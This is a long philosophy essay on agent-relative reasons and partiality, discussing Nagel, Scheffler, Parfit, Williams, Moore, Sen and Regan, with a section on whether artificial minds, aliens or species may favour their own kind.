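Someone could reply that I have no reason to learn the sonatas unless the world would be better for it. Nagel thought this position was logically possible but could see no motive for it except a wish to eliminate personal perspectives from ethics. That seems a fair response to someone who assumes that every real reason must be impersonal, but it does not refute an independent argument for that conclusion. The distinction between adopted and involuntary concerns is also less clear than Nagel's examples suggest.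 He counted our concern for particular people as adopted, but parents do not usually decide to love their children as one might decide to learn the piano.

Nagel illustrated constraints with a car accident on a lonely road at night. You run to the nearest house to borrow a car for your badly injured friends, but the frightened owner locks herself in the bathroom, leaving you with her small grandchild. You might get her to give up the keys by twisting the child's arm. A hurt arm is a much smaller evil than your friends not reaching hospital, yet many people think there is a powerful reason not to do it. Nagel suggested that someone who aims at an evil has to be guided by it. If the child were not in pain, you would have to twist harder, even though pain should make you stop. He admitted that this explanation cast some doubt on whether constraints are valid.

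### Permission to do less than the best

Nagel did not say exactly how much reasons of autonomy allow us to do for ourselves. Samuel Scheffler proposed a limit in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). Consequentialism, in its usual form, requires everyone to bring about the best available outcome, judged impartially. Scheffler added a prerogative, which permits people to give extra weight to their own interests.

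Let V(O) be the impartial value of an outcome O, and let C(O, P) be what it would cost the agent to bring about O rather than P. The agent may then bring about P if, for every better outcome O that is available,

V(O) − V(P) ≤ M × C(O, P)

The multiplier M determines how much extra weight agents may give to their own losses. If M is zero, only the best outcome is permissible, as in ordinary consequentialism.

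Suppose a pianist has an important audition on the day that a charity needs a driver. She would lose 10 units of well-being by missing the audition, and other people would gain 40 if she drove, so driving would be better by 30 units overall. If M is 4, she may go to the audition, because 30 is less than 4 × 10. If the others would gain 60, driving would be better by 50, and she would have to drive. The turning point is a gain of 50 for the others, so in effect she may count her own losses five times as heavily as theirs.

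Scheffler's argument does not depend on realism. He defends the prerogative by pointing out that people naturally care about their own projects far more than an impartial ranking would justify, and that a moral theory can reasonably take account of this. Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much*, complains that most philosophers introduce such permissions without defending them. In his view, an appeal to our intuitions is not enough, because we need to know why there should be any limit on the requirement to do good. Scheffler does offer a reason, but it is open to question, because people also naturally hold grudges and few would say that morality should make room for those.

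Kagan also objected that the prerogative allows people to do harm. The formula compares outcomes regardless of how they come about. If the pianist may let strangers go without 50 units of benefit to gain 10 for herself, she may also take 50 units away from them to gain 10. Adding a constraint against harming people could block this, but Scheffler doubted that anyone could justify such constraints.

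Derek Parfit, who was certainly a realist, reached a similar position about reasons. In *Parfit's Ethics*, Chappell describes Parfit's view that some things matter objectively, so everyone has reason to care about them whatever they want. Parfit rejected Rational Egoism because it counts reasonable people as irrational. In one of his cases, a man chooses a painful death that will save several others, although he knows he would otherwise have a good life free of remorse. On that theory his choice is irrational, but it is hard to see what mistake he is making.

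In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that when one act would be impartially best and another would be better for ourselves or people close to us, we often have sufficient reason to do either. We have sufficient reason to do something when the reasons for doing anything else are not stronger, so in these cases we would not have to sacrifice ourselves. Unlike Sidgwick, Parfit thought that we can weigh personal reasons against impartial ones, though often only imprecisely. If I could save a stranger's life by enduring a moment's discomfort, the impartial reason would clearly be stronger.

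Parfit expected much more agreement about moral rules. Hooker (2021) explains in *Parfit's Final Arguments in Normative Ethics* that Parfit asked which rules everyone could rationally choose for everybody to accept, everywhere and for ever. The choice would affect so many lives that impartial reasons would be strong enough to justify choosing the rules that are best for everyone, even if those rules were bad for the chooser's own family. Parfit used this argument to support his claim that the best forms of the main moral theories agree, and that their defenders were "climbing the same mountain from different sides".

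But people can agree on rules for impartial reasons and still end up with different aims. Hooker thinks the best versions of these theories all include duties to one's own family and friends. Two parents might then choose the rule that parents should put their own children first, because they both think it would be best for children in general. If each parent's child later needed the same dose of antivenom, following the rule would mean each parent trying to get it for their own child.

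### What makes one's own child special

Broad described common sense as holding that special relationships are the ultimate ground of our obligations to the people close to us. Philosophers now disagree about whether they are. Simon Keller's book *Partiality* (2013) compares three explanations, which trace our reasons to our projects, to our relationships, or to the individuals we love. All three are compatible with realism, because they concern which facts give us reasons, not what makes claims about reasons true.

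If the reasons come from our projects, as Williams's argument suggests, I should favour my daughter because caring for her is central to my life. But then a father who has never taken any interest in his daughter would have no special reason to help her, since caring for her is not one of his projects. Most people would say that he has had a reason all along and has ignored it.

Niko Kolodny argues in "Love as Valuing a Relationship" (2003) that the relationship itself is valuable and gives the people in it reasons to care for each other. The indifferent father has a reason to care for the girl because he is her father. This also explains why we should not exchange an old friend for a new one who is kinder and funnier. A harder case is a pair of violent gang members who have been loyal to each other for twenty years. If a long shared history is enough, they have special reasons to protect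 each other from the police. If only worthwhile relationships provide such reasons, we need a way to tell which ones are worthwhile without just consulting our feelings about them.

Keller objects that Kolodny's explanation focuses on the wrong thing. A woman who sits up all night with her sick sister does it for her sister, and would probably find it odd to say that she was responding to the value of sisterhood. Keller therefore thinks that our reasons to favour someone we love come from that person's value. The difficulty is that other people are just as valuable. If my daughter and another girl are ill in neighbouring beds, whatever makes my daughter matter makes the other girl matter equally.

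Keller answers that my relationship with my daughter is an enabler, like the ability to swim in the case of the drowning child. The reason to help her is her own value, but it gives me these special reasons only because I am her father. This seems to describe a parent's thoughts better than the other explanations do. It does not explain why being someone's father should make such a difference, a question Kolodny says more about.

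The parents of the two sick girls would have different aims even on Keller's view, which might seem to make partial reasons agent-neutral because the reason itself is just that this girl is valuable and needs help. Each girl's value would give special reasons only to her own parents, so if there were only one bed in intensive care, each family would have reason to want it for its own daughter.

### Duties and prerogatives

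Whether partial reasons guarantee opposed aims depends mostly on whether they amount to duties or only to permissions. Suppose Ann's child and Ben's child both need a treatment that only one of them can have. Without it, Ann's child will lose *x* years of life and Ben's will lose *y*. If parents have a duty to count their own child's loss *k* times as heavily as another child's, Ann should try to get the treatment for her child whenever *kx* is greater than *y*, and Ben should do the same for his whenever *ky* is greater than *x*.

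Suppose *k* is 3, so each parent must give their own child's loss three times the weight of the other child's. Without the treatment, Ann's child would lose 20 years and Ben's would lose 30. Ann must try to get the treatment for her own child, because 60 is greater than 30, and Ben must do the same for his, because 90 is greater than 20. Their aims are opposed, and neither may give way. If the losses were 10 years and 40 years, Ann would have to let Ben's child have the treatment, because 30 is less than 40, and they would share an aim. In general, a duty of this kind guarantees opposed aims whenever each child's loss is less than *k* times the other's.

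Under a prerogative like Scheffler's, there is always at least one outcome that everyone may work for together, however large M is. The impartially best outcome always passes his test, because there is no better outcome to compare it with. When the losses are 20 years and 30 years, Ann and Ben may both try to get the treatment for Ben's child. But if losing the treatment would be bad enough for Ann, she may compete for it instead.

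We assumed earlier that people do what they know they have most reason to do. This does not settle what Ann will do if she has sufficient reason to act either way, as Parfit thought people often do. She might give way out of sympathy for Ben or fight for the treatment out of love for her child, and she could know the whole moral truth in either case. Broad's soldiers have less freedom, since on the common-sense view each may have a duty to fight for his own country, even though he accepts that his enemy has the same duty to fight for the other side.

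## Reasons to favour one's own kind

Many people would add a circle for the human species just inside the outermost of Broad's circles. They would save a human stranger before a dog, both because the stranger has more to lose and because the stranger is a fellow human. If belonging to the same kind gives humans a special reason to favour each other, members of other kinds presumably have similar reasons to favour their own.

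### Nozick's principle

In his 1983 review of Tom Regan's *The Case for Animal Rights*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick wondered whether species might matter in itself. Regan had argued partly from the fact that some humans have mental abilities no greater than those of some animals, so superior ability cannot explain why every human should count for more. In a passage that *Robert Nozick on nonhuman animals* (Milburn 2017) quotes, Nozick suggested that simply being human might command special respect only from other humans. This would follow from a broader principle that members of every species may favour their own to some extent, even though an impartial judge would not.

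Nozick accepted that the principle was fully general. If lions were moral agents, he said, nobody could criticise them for putting other lions first. The same would be true of intelligent aliens, and of artificial minds if they formed a kind of their own.

The principle that *p* may give extra weight to members of *p*'s own species is agent-relative. It is easy to confuse with the agent-neutral view that humans matter more than other creatures. If that view were true, a lion that understood it would have to put humans before lions, and humans and lions could agree about which outcomes to aim at.

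Suppose a refuge can hold either 1,000 humans or 1,500 aliens, all of whom would have equally good lives there. On a neutral view, the aliens should have it. But if everyone may count members of their own species double, the humans may count themselves as 2,000 and try to keep the refuge. Since the neutral view already favours the aliens, a conflict can arise even if only the humans are partial. Nozick's principle permits this partiality but does not require it, so the humans may also give way.

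Nozick offered little argument for the principle, but he did add that we see humans as part of human history, civilisation and family life, and see animals against a different background. As Milburn (2018) explains in *Nozick's Libertarian Critique of Regan*, he thought the total difference between these "two rich tapestries" might justify a difference in treatment, but he worried that scoundrels could also claim that some differences are too complicated to state. He did not think the lack of a worked-out theory mattered much, because hardly anyone had tried to produce one. By 2014, de Lazari-Radek and Singer had concluded the opposite: if nobody had found a convincing reason to favour one's own species, there probably wasn't one.

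### Williams's benevolent aliens

The best-known attempt to find a reason for favouring one's own kind is Bernard Williams's late lecture *The Human Prejudice*. Williams argued that people who put humans first need only mean that humans are more important *to us*. Critics often assume that such people must think humans are important absolutely, from the point of view of the universe, but Williams replied that the universe has no point of view. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first asking how rational or self-aware they are.

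Peter Singer thinks that properties like rationality and self-awareness, rather than species, should guide how we treat a being. Williams asked why these properties should matter if being human does not. We do value them, but we also value being human. He thought that calling the world simply better for containing them would bring back the idea that the universe favours some beings over others.

Singer, a utilitarian, answers that these properties matter because they affect how much a creature can suffer or enjoy. Utilitarians often imagine an ideal observer who is equally aware of everyone's experiences. Williams objected that anyone who really took in all the world's suffering would want to annihilate the planet. Singer and the Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu replied that the observer would take in all the happiness too. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) defends Williams by suggesting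 that so much suffering might be unbearable whatever joy came with it. That may be true, but it mainly shows the limits of what a human mind could bear, not that the suffering outweighs the happiness.

Williams raised a harder problem by imagining alien visitors who are benevolent, reasonable and much more successful than we are at running peaceful societies. They might painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Or they might conclude, after studying our history, that our prejudices are beyond reform and that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. Some humans would resist. Others might collaborate, because they think that morality consists of principles that any rational being could share, and the aliens' case might satisfy those principles. If these collaborators felt reluctant, they could not be sure that their reluctance wasn't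 just another self-serving prejudice. Williams thought the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

The resisters would be appealing to loyalty to their species. Williams argued that we already have this ethical concept and use it whenever we give someone special consideration for being human. We seldom notice because no other creature on Earth can use the same concept "with a different application". An intelligent alien could think "they're one of us" about other aliens, and if that thought gives humans a reason to favour their own kind, it is hard to see why it would not give the aliens one too.

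### A realist version

Williams thought that nobody could condemn humans' loyalty to their own kind from a standpoint outside human life, because no such standpoint exists. Moral realists reject that view, so they have to allow that this loyalty might be a mistake. But they can also claim that, as a matter of moral truth, each agent has special reason to favour its own kind. This claim gives humans no cosmic importance, since it treats every kind alike. Grau makes a related point against Savulescu, who thinks that reasons come from the value of things and not from our desires. Grau says that such reasons, if they exist, could include reasons for humans to care about humanity.

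A realist cannot use one of Williams's best arguments. Williams could say that Singer's concern for suffering has no firmer foundation than our concern for humanity, because both are just things people care about. A realist has to admit that suffering might matter objectively while species membership does not.

The realist can also hold that the resisters need not find any error in the aliens' reasoning. They could accept that the universe would be better without humans, and even that the aliens have good reason to remove them, and still have good reason to fight back. Williams quotes the egoist Max Stirner, who said that a tiger attacking him is in the right, and that he is also in the right when he strikes it down. A tiger does not act on moral reasons, but the aliens would, so the remark could be literally true of them.

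According to Grau, Singer answered Williams's question by saying "I'm on the side that does what is right". He thought it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge could ever find no alternative to removing us. But he said that if removing us really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should reject the tribal instinct to side with our species. This reply assumes that only one side can be doing what is right, but both might be if some moral reasons are agent-relative. Singer needs an independent argument for impartiality, which his answer to Williams does not supply.

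Savulescu suggested that self-interest might justify resistance even if morality did not. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams was asking whether universal moral principles could justify it. Self-interest also doesn't cover every case. Suppose the aliens promised everyone now alive a long and happy life but prevented any further births. Most of us would have little selfish reason to resist, but many people would still want to.

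Kieran Setiya defends a position close to Williams's in *Humanism* (2019). He argues that some of our reasons to care about humans do not extend to other animals, and that humans have certain rights against us that animals lack. His view gives equal worth to people who have had severe cognitive disabilities from birth, which is hard to do on theories that base worth on mental ability.

Our reasons to favour humans could be agent-relative or agent-neutral. If we should care especially about humans because they are our own species, the reason is agent-relative, and intelligent aliens should care especially about each other. If we should care especially about humans just because they are human, the reason is agent-neutral, and aliens have the same reason to put humans first. The agent-neutral view would avoid any conflict between us and the aliens, but it is hard to believe that an alien who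 understood morality would rescue a human stranger before another alien.

### Two patriots and one resource

Alasdair MacIntyre, in his lecture *Is Patriotism a Virtue?* (1984), described a conflict of this kind between two human communities that each need exclusive use of the same natural resources to survive. An impartial morality would count every individual equally and divide the resources accordingly. Patriotism requires each community's members to promote its interests and, when its survival is at stake, to be willing to go to war.

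Each patriot can know everything the other knows and agree that the other is acting as a patriot should. Because MacIntyre was describing a duty, neither is free to give way, whereas someone following Nozick's principle would be.

MacIntyre distinguished patriots from people who support their country only because it serves some great ideal. In the First World War, Max Weber supported Germany as the champion of *Kultur*, while Émile Durkheim supported France as the champion of civilisation. If Durkheim's argument was correct, a German had as much reason as a Frenchman to hope that France would win. Similarly, if cleverer or kinder aliens arrived, people who favour humanity because humans are especially clever or kind would have to favour the aliens instead.

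MacIntyre defended patriotism on the grounds that people learn morality in a particular community and depend on that community to keep them moral. But he also thought patriotism was a permanent source of moral danger, because it exempts some of the nation's fundamental interests from criticism. His argument supports loyalty to a nation or a town better than loyalty to a species, because the people who teach someone right from wrong, though all human, are a small group and not humanity as a whole.

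### The comparison with racism

Singer and others call favouritism towards one's own species "speciesism", by analogy with racism. A passage in Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* makes the comparison especially uncomfortable. Sidgwick was only reporting the common-sense view of duties of kindness. He listed family, friends, benefactors, neighbours and fellow countrymen, then added that perhaps we owe more to people of our own race than to others, and generally "to human beings in proportion to their affinity to ourselves". The view he reported treated race, like family and country, as a reason for favouritism. If common sense was badly wrong about race, it is weak evidence that we should favour our own species.

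Williams thought that favouring humans worked differently from racism. When racists have had to defend themselves, they have seldom relied on race alone, and have made false claims about intelligence or character instead. "It's a human being" seems to be a reason without any such support. Savulescu replied that this difference is an accident, since racists could have treated race as a basic reason too. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have worked, and never claimed that the difference proved favouring humans acceptable. This is a fair reading of Williams, but it does not answer the objection, because a racist who sincerely cited race as a basic reason would be no better than one who lied about intelligence.

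Williams also replied that animals cannot ask us to justify ourselves, so the only question is how we should treat them, whereas a white man who thinks that is the only question about black people is already prejudiced. But this reply does not apply to aliens or artificial minds that could ask us for a justification. "You're not one of us" might sound to them much as it has sounded to victims of racism.

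Jeff McMahan makes two further objections in *Bernard Williams*, a reminiscence of his former teacher. He thinks the partiality we may show depends on how significant the relationship is, and he puts shared species with shared race, at the opposite end of the scale from parenthood. He also thinks that even shared citizenship gives an individual hardly any more reason to help one stranger than another.

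McMahan also distinguishes helping from harming. I have much more reason to protect my own child than to protect a stranger, but my reason not to kill the stranger would be hardly any stronger if he were my child. If the same is true of species, I might be allowed to throw a life-preserver to a human before an alien, but not to push the alien off a raft to make room. MacIntyre's patriots would then find it much harder to justify a war. The reason not to kill would also count against the aliens' plan to remove us. But it would not settle who should get the empty refuge, which both sides could want without having harmed anybody.

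### Biology and shared life

Savulescu also argues that species is an arbitrary basis for concern. He says that being human just means being able to interbreed or having certain chromosomes, and neither seems morally important. He asks us to suppose that half of our neighbours turned out to be made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't be very bothered. Grau agrees, but says that we care about whether someone is human in an everyday sense, which is much older than genetics. Our silicon neighbours would count as human in that sense.

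Travis Timmerman tests this everyday idea with two cases. Anomaly is the daughter of human parents, but a mutation has made her a different species genetically. She looks like any other baby, although her mental abilities will never exceed those of an average dog. Irene is a woman with human DNA and similar mental abilities, but a wicked scientist has made her look exactly like a dog. A genetic definition of "human" leaves out Anomaly, and one based on observable traits leaves out Irene. Timmerman thinks people would give up favouring humans as such once they saw this. Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, expects them to insist that both are obviously human and to reject the definitions instead.

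Jaquet is probably right about how people would react. The everyday idea may also help with an objection that Ng (2021) reports in *Humanism*, that humanists rely on a fixed human essence that neither scientists nor historians should believe in. But somebody who insists that Anomaly and Irene are human still has to explain why being human matters. Douglas MacLean looks for the explanation in practices that all humans share and that help make our lives human. One example, from Cora Diamond, is that we do not eat our dead. MacLean thinks that such practices make "it's a human being" a moral reason, and that an infant in danger therefore has a right to our help that a dolphin in danger does not.

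Shared life is a more promising basis for partiality than chromosomes, but it does not single out our species. I share much more of my life with my dog than with someone on another continent whom I will never meet. Perhaps it is enough that the distant stranger and I live in similar ways, but then aliens who brought up children and buried their dead might be our kind too. If actual contact is what counts, we are favouring people because of our relationships with them, not because they are human.

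Kagan (2016), in *What's wrong with speciesism?*, doubts that most people favour humans as such. He thinks they accept what he calls modal personism, the view that it matters whether someone is a person, with abilities such as self-awareness, or could have been one. This would explain why people give special weight to a human with severe cognitive disabilities. But it would give humans no reason to favour humans over intelligent aliens, who are also persons. So if Kagan is right, common sense gives less support to reasons to favour one's own kind than it seems to.

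### How much extra weight

Even someone who accepts such reasons has to decide how strong they are, and *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong 2025) points out how much could depend on this. There are about ten billion billion insects. If each has a millionth of the average human's capacity for pleasure and pain, which Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think is not an unreasonable guess, together they have the capacity of ten trillion humans, more than a thousand times the human population. If moral concern should be proportional to this capacity, a person who wanted humanity's interests to come first overall would have to count each human more than a thousand times as heavily as a neutral view does, which is far more than McMahan's weak special relation could justify.

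If humans outrank insects because our minds are more sophisticated, as many people would say, then future AI systems with still more sophisticated minds might outrank us. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it suspiciously self-serving to hold that humans are just above some threshold of moral status and that nothing could ever have a higher status. Agent-relative reasons avoid this problem because they do not depend on humans ranking highest. A human could admit that an AI system's interests matter more from a neutral point of view and still give humans some extra weight. The AI system could also give extra weight to its own kind, and its claim would already be stronger from the neutral point of view.

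Jeff Sebo takes a more impartial approach in *The Moral Circle*, one of the books that Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong review. He thinks that humans may give themselves some priority because they have bonds with one another, are often better placed to help those nearby, and must look after themselves to keep looking after others. He adds that our species is still at an early stage of learning, and that we might have a duty to devote most of our resources to nonhumans once we could do so sustainably. Except for the bonds, these are mostly impartial reasons for humans to favour themselves, and an artificial mind that cared equally about everybody could want humans to act on them.

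### Minds that can be copied, merged or redesigned

Williams noted that humans and aliens could not blend into one population by having children together, as two human peoples can. The boundaries between kinds of artificial mind might be much less stable. Suppose one such mind makes a thousand copies of itself. At first they share a design, origin and memories, so they are one kind by almost any test. If engineers then redesign half of them, the copies still share an origin but no longer a design, and Nozick's principle leaves open whether origin or design makes a kind.

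Neither shared origin nor shared design seems to be the right test on its own. If only origin matters, a mind would have special reason to favour a distant descendant that engineers had altered until it shared none of its ancestor's concerns. If only design matters, it would have special reason to favour a stranger built from the same blueprint, and perhaps less reason to favour a companion of many years after an upgrade.

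Suppose a mind changes gradually through a hundred versions, each slightly different from the one before. It would be odd to call versions 50 and 51 different kinds. But if no two neighbouring versions differ in kind, then versions 1 and 100 are the same kind, however little they have in common. We could avoid this by replacing kinds with degrees of affinity, as common-sense morality does in Sidgwick's account. Version 1 would then have more reason to help version 10 than version 90, and version 100 would have more reason to help version 90. Their aims could be opposed even though no boundary between kinds separated them.

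If a human and an artificial mind merged into a single mind that belonged to both kinds, it might have equal reason to favour each, and so no special reason to side with one against the other. But before the merger, each might have reason to refuse, much as a patriot might refuse to see his country absorbed by its neighbour even if the merged country would have no more wars.

Shared life again seems a better test than origin or design. Two copies that lived apart would gradually lose their special reasons to favour each other, and artificial minds that had lived among humans for generations might become part of the same community, like the silicon neighbours. On this test, a new mind would have no special reason to side with other artificial minds just because they were artificial. Its reasons to favour others would depend a good deal on who had brought it up, worked with it and kept it company.

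## Arguments that every genuine reason must be shared

G. E. Moore and Thomas Nagel argued that every reason for one person must be a reason for everyone. If they are right, reasons to favour oneself, one's family or one's kind cannot be basic. Brian Medlin argued that nobody can coherently accept egoism, and his argument would also count against milder forms of partiality. More recently, Christine Korsgaard has argued that reasons are public, much as the meanings of words are. A sound argument of this kind could show, without first settling which moral theory is true, that the moral facts give everyone the same aims.

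### Moore on "my own good"

Moore set out his argument in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He was attacking the egoist who thinks that each person should ultimately pursue only his or her own greatest happiness. Moore asked what such a person could mean by "my own good". If I enjoy a concert, the enjoyment is mine, but the goodness of the enjoyment does not belong to me or to anybody else. From this he argued:

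1. To call something my own good can only mean that it is good absolutely that I should have it.
2. The only reason I can have to aim at something is that it is good absolutely.
3. If it is good absolutely that I should have something, everyone else has as much reason as I do to aim at my having it.

Moore thought that my reason to pursue my happiness must be a reason for everyone, and that this made egoism contradictory. If I should aim at nothing but my own happiness, he argued, it must be the only good thing. But the egoist has to say the same about each other person's happiness, so many different things would each be the only good thing.

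Sidgwick said that an egoist could call his own happiness the rational end *for him*. Moore considered four things "for him" might mean: that the happiness belongs only to the egoist, that he does most for the general good by pursuing it, that he wants it or thinks it good, or that it is especially fitting for him to aim at it. The fourth comes closest to what Sidgwick needed. Moore replied that to call this aim fitting is to say that it is good absolutely that the egoist should have it, so everyone would have a reason to want him to have it.

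The first premise is hard to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* notes that Moore struggled to make sense of claims about what is good for someone, but most people have no trouble with them. Schroeder (2007) points out in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and 'Good'* that a tax policy can be good for Dick Cheney's friends without being good, and that rain is good for trees. If "my own good" just means what benefits me, I can know what it is without deciding whether the world is better for my having it.

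Moore could give up the first premise and still insist that a benefit to me gives me no reason unless it is good absolutely. He thought of morality in this way from the start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy*, he took fundamental moral judgements to ascribe goodness or badness to states of affairs. If all reasons come from a property that a state of affairs simply has, it is natural to think that everyone who can bring about that state has the same reason to do so.

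C. D. Broad replied by separating what is good from what each person should aim at. He imagined an egoist, A, who admits that if one of his experiences is good, an exactly similar experience of B's is equally good. A claims only that his duty is to produce good experiences in himself, and he accepts that B has no duty to produce them in A. On this view, there are as many ultimate ends as there are agents. The view is consistent, though it contradicts Sidgwick's axiom that a rational being should aim at good generally. Broad thought Moore had simply assumed that there must be one state of affairs that everyone should aim at.

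Broad conceded that some people have to reject egoism. An egoist must sometimes take a small benefit for himself even when someone else loses much more by it. Anyone who finds it self-evident that the right act always has the best consequences cannot accept this. So Moore's argument works against egoists who share his consequentialism, but not against non-consequentialists such as Ross.

Shaver's *The Decline of Egoism* (2022) describes most of the early arguments against egoism as poor, but finds one plausible: that facts other than the agent's self-interest can justify an action or make it right. This may well refute egoism, but it does not show that reasons are shared. If I have promised to meet you at noon, my reason to be there need not have anything to do with my self-interest, but my neighbour does not share it.

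### Value relative to a position

Broad's egoist agrees with everyone else about what is good, but Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, suggested in 1982 that goodness itself might vary with a person's position. If so, I would have reason to aim at what is good relative to me. Moore's third premise would fail, because an outcome that is good relative to me might be bad relative to you.

Sen (1992), in *Objectivity and Position*, compares moral evaluation with observation. The moon looks small from Earth, but it looked big to Neil Armstrong standing on it. Neither observation is subjective, since anyone else in the same place could confirm it. Sen thinks a person's part in an outcome can similarly affect how that person should evaluate it. Othello cannot regard Desdemona's death as other people can, because he strangled her. Someone who shares all of Othello's values but had nothing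 to do with the murder could correctly judge the death to be less bad than Othello should.

Moral realists can accept this idea. In his Dewey Lectures, Sen argued that values can depend on position and still be objective, as long as they meet a condition he called authorship invariance. Roughly, how bad Desdemona's death is from Othello's position should not depend on who is judging, so her maid can judge it as accurately as Othello can.

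Michael Smith also defends relative value. In one of his examples, which Hammerton discusses, a child narrowly escapes being crushed by a falling tree. Everyone can recognise that it is good that someone has escaped injury. But if the child is mine, the outcome is also good because *my* child has escaped, and a passer-by cannot appreciate it in that way. On this approach, an outcome is good relative to me if it is fitting for me to want it. A realist can add that what is fitting for me to want does not depend on what I actually want.

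### Regan's objection to Sen

The best-known reply to Sen is *Against Evaluator Relativity* (1983) by Donald Regan (not Tom Regan, the defender of animal rights). Regan conceded that Moore was wrong to call egoism self-contradictory, and that relative values can be universal as long as something about the people explains the difference in their values. It would be arbitrary to require Jones to value wilderness and Smith to value energy-intensive activities if nothing about either man explained why, but not to require each of them to put his own child first.

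Regan nevertheless thought Moore was partly right. Consequentialists explain why an act is right by pointing to the goodness of its consequences. Regan argued that goodness cannot explain this if it is relative to people.

Sen had pointed out that Mount Everest might be beautiful from five miles to the south but not from five miles to the east. Regan agreed that both judgements could be true, since different patterns of light reach the two places. But suppose Jones's son Tommy has broken his leg. Jones thinks this is terrible, while Smith thinks it is a shame but not so bad. Regan found nothing here corresponding to the two patterns of light. Jones sees "my son's broken leg" and Smith sees "somebody else's son's broken leg", but these are two descriptions of the same leg.

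Regan then asked what "good from Jones's point of view" could mean. On one reading, Jones can say simply that the outcome is good. But suppose Smith rightly helps his own son, John, when he could have helped Tommy. Jones would have to say that Smith acted rightly but produced a worse outcome than he could have. Jones could explain why Smith was right only by appealing to Smith's evaluation of the outcome, which Jones thinks is false. On another reading, the phrase means only that Jones is supposed to bring the outcome about, so it cannot explain *why* he is supposed to.

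Regan thought Sen had a third meaning in mind, on which every judgement of value is relative to a position, just as every view of Everest is a view from somewhere. Jones and Smith then both know that one outcome is best from Jones's position and another is best from Smith's. Regan asks why Jones should act on the value from his own position rather than the value from Smith's.

Regan did not think "Because it's mine" was enough to explain why Jones should act on his own evaluation. Jones is Tommy's father, so in one sense he does occupy that position. But he also accepts that the broken leg is less bad from the position of someone who is not Tommy's father, and nothing in the two evaluations determines which he should act on. He could add a principle that everyone should promote what is good from his or her own position. That principle would then explain much of why his act is right, and the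 goodness of the consequences would not be enough by itself.

This is a good objection to anyone who wants to keep the traditional consequentialist explanation of right action while allowing parents to favour their own children, but a much weaker one to agent-relative reasons. Followers of Broad or Ross never claimed that the goodness of outcomes explains all our duties, and can say that Jones should help Tommy because he is Tommy's father. Regan admitted that his argument against the third interpretation was weaker than the others, and that we might not need as complete an explanation as an impartial theory offers.

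Regan also gave a reason, which he believed he owed to Parfit, to prefer Broad's approach to Sen's. Most parents who put their own children first would admit that, even from their own point of view, a benefit to their child is only as good as the same benefit to the child next door, but they would still help their own child. Thomas (1997), in *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, amends Sen's proposal in a similar spirit, arguing that the relativity belongs in the theory of practical reasoning and not in the theory of value.

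Regan also objects that if everyone should promote what is good relative to themselves, people must sometimes advise others to act wrongly. Suppose that Jones can help either Tommy or John and asks Smith what to do. On this theory, Jones should help Tommy. But Smith should advise him to help John, because that advice will have the best results relative to Smith, even though Smith knows that helping John would be wrong for Jones. An impartial consequentialist may also have to give insincere advice, for example to someone who always does the opposite of what he is told, but that advice would at least aim at getting him to do the right thing.

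Hammerton replies that common sense forbids us to manipulate other people into acting wrongly. A defender of relative value can allow for this by counting Smith's manipulation of Jones as worse, relative to Smith, than Jones's failure to help Smith's son. Regan had considered a similar proposal, that Smith should care directly about whether Jones acts rightly, and dismissed it as too gimmicky. It may be, but a realist need not be consequentialist about everything and can say that Smith has a duty to be honest. This duty would limit what Smith may do for his son without giving Smith and Jones the same aim.

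### Whether "good relative to me" means anything

Schroeder doubts that we understand relative goodness. He compares the theory that everyone should bring about what is good relative to them with the theory that everyone should bring about what is *orange* relative to them. If "good relative to" is just a technical term for whatever ranking gives each person the right duties, the two theories are the same, and the first sounds more attractive only because it contains the word "good".

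A technical term can be legitimate even if it matches no everyday concept. Nobody had an everyday concept of an electron, but physicists had good reason to believe in electrons because of what they explained. Schroeder thinks that defenders of relative goodness also want their theory to inherit the appeal of ordinary consequentialism, which requires us to have some grasp of relative goodness before we accept the theory.

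Schroeder does not think that ordinary language provides the concept of being good relative to someone. "Good for me" usually means that something benefits me. But a father who makes a great sacrifice for his daughter does what is worse for himself, even though it is supposed to be better relative to him. "Good from my point of view" is no more helpful if it means that something seems good to me. The father's special duty would then depend on his having a false view of how much his daughter matters. Schroeder adds that Nagel never explained the concept either. Nagel distinguished two kinds of reasons and then wrote as if there were two corresponding kinds of value.

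Some philosophers reply that we use the concept of relative value more often than Schroeder thinks. In Hammerton's example, a parent rescues two strangers from a flood and leaves her own child to drown. We might say she should have realised that her child's death was worse from her position as a parent. This is a moral criticism, so "worse" does not mean worse for her. Cullity's *Neutral and Relative Value* (2015) begins with a more ordinary case, in which his daughter gets a job that your son also wanted. He concludes that we can make sense of relative value, but that a consequentialist theory based on it is not plausible.

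The idea that what is good relative to me is what it is fitting for me to want might also answer Schroeder, but he objects to it. Suppose that saving my child is better relative to me, although saving two strangers would be better from a neutral point of view. If all goodness is relative to someone, "better from a neutral point of view" presumably means better relative to everyone. That includes me, so saving the strangers would also have to be better relative to me. Jussi Suikkanen suggests avoiding this problem by defining neutral goodness as what it would be fitting for an impartial spectator to want.

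Agent-relative reasons do not depend on that repair, though it seems reasonable. Schroeder accepts that a theory can rank outcomes separately for each agent, and objects only to calling these rankings a kind of goodness. Even if "good relative to me" means nothing, we can still understand the claim that I have more reason than you to save my daughter. To refute that claim, Moore would need an argument that reasons can come only from what is good absolutely, and neither Regan nor Schroeder provides one.

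### Nagel on practical solipsism

Nagel's argument in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) does not start from goodness. A solipsist believes that his own mind is the only one. Nagel thought that people who recognise only agent-relative reasons make a practical version of this mistake. They may believe that others exist, but they do not fully treat them as real when they think about what to do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

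1. I am one person among many who are equally real, so I must be able to think about myself impersonally, leaving out the fact that this person is me.
2. Whatever I judge about myself in the first person, I must also be able to judge, in the same sense, about that person considered impersonally.
3. When I judge that I have a reason to do something, I accept a justification for wanting it done. Nagel called this the motivational content of the judgement.
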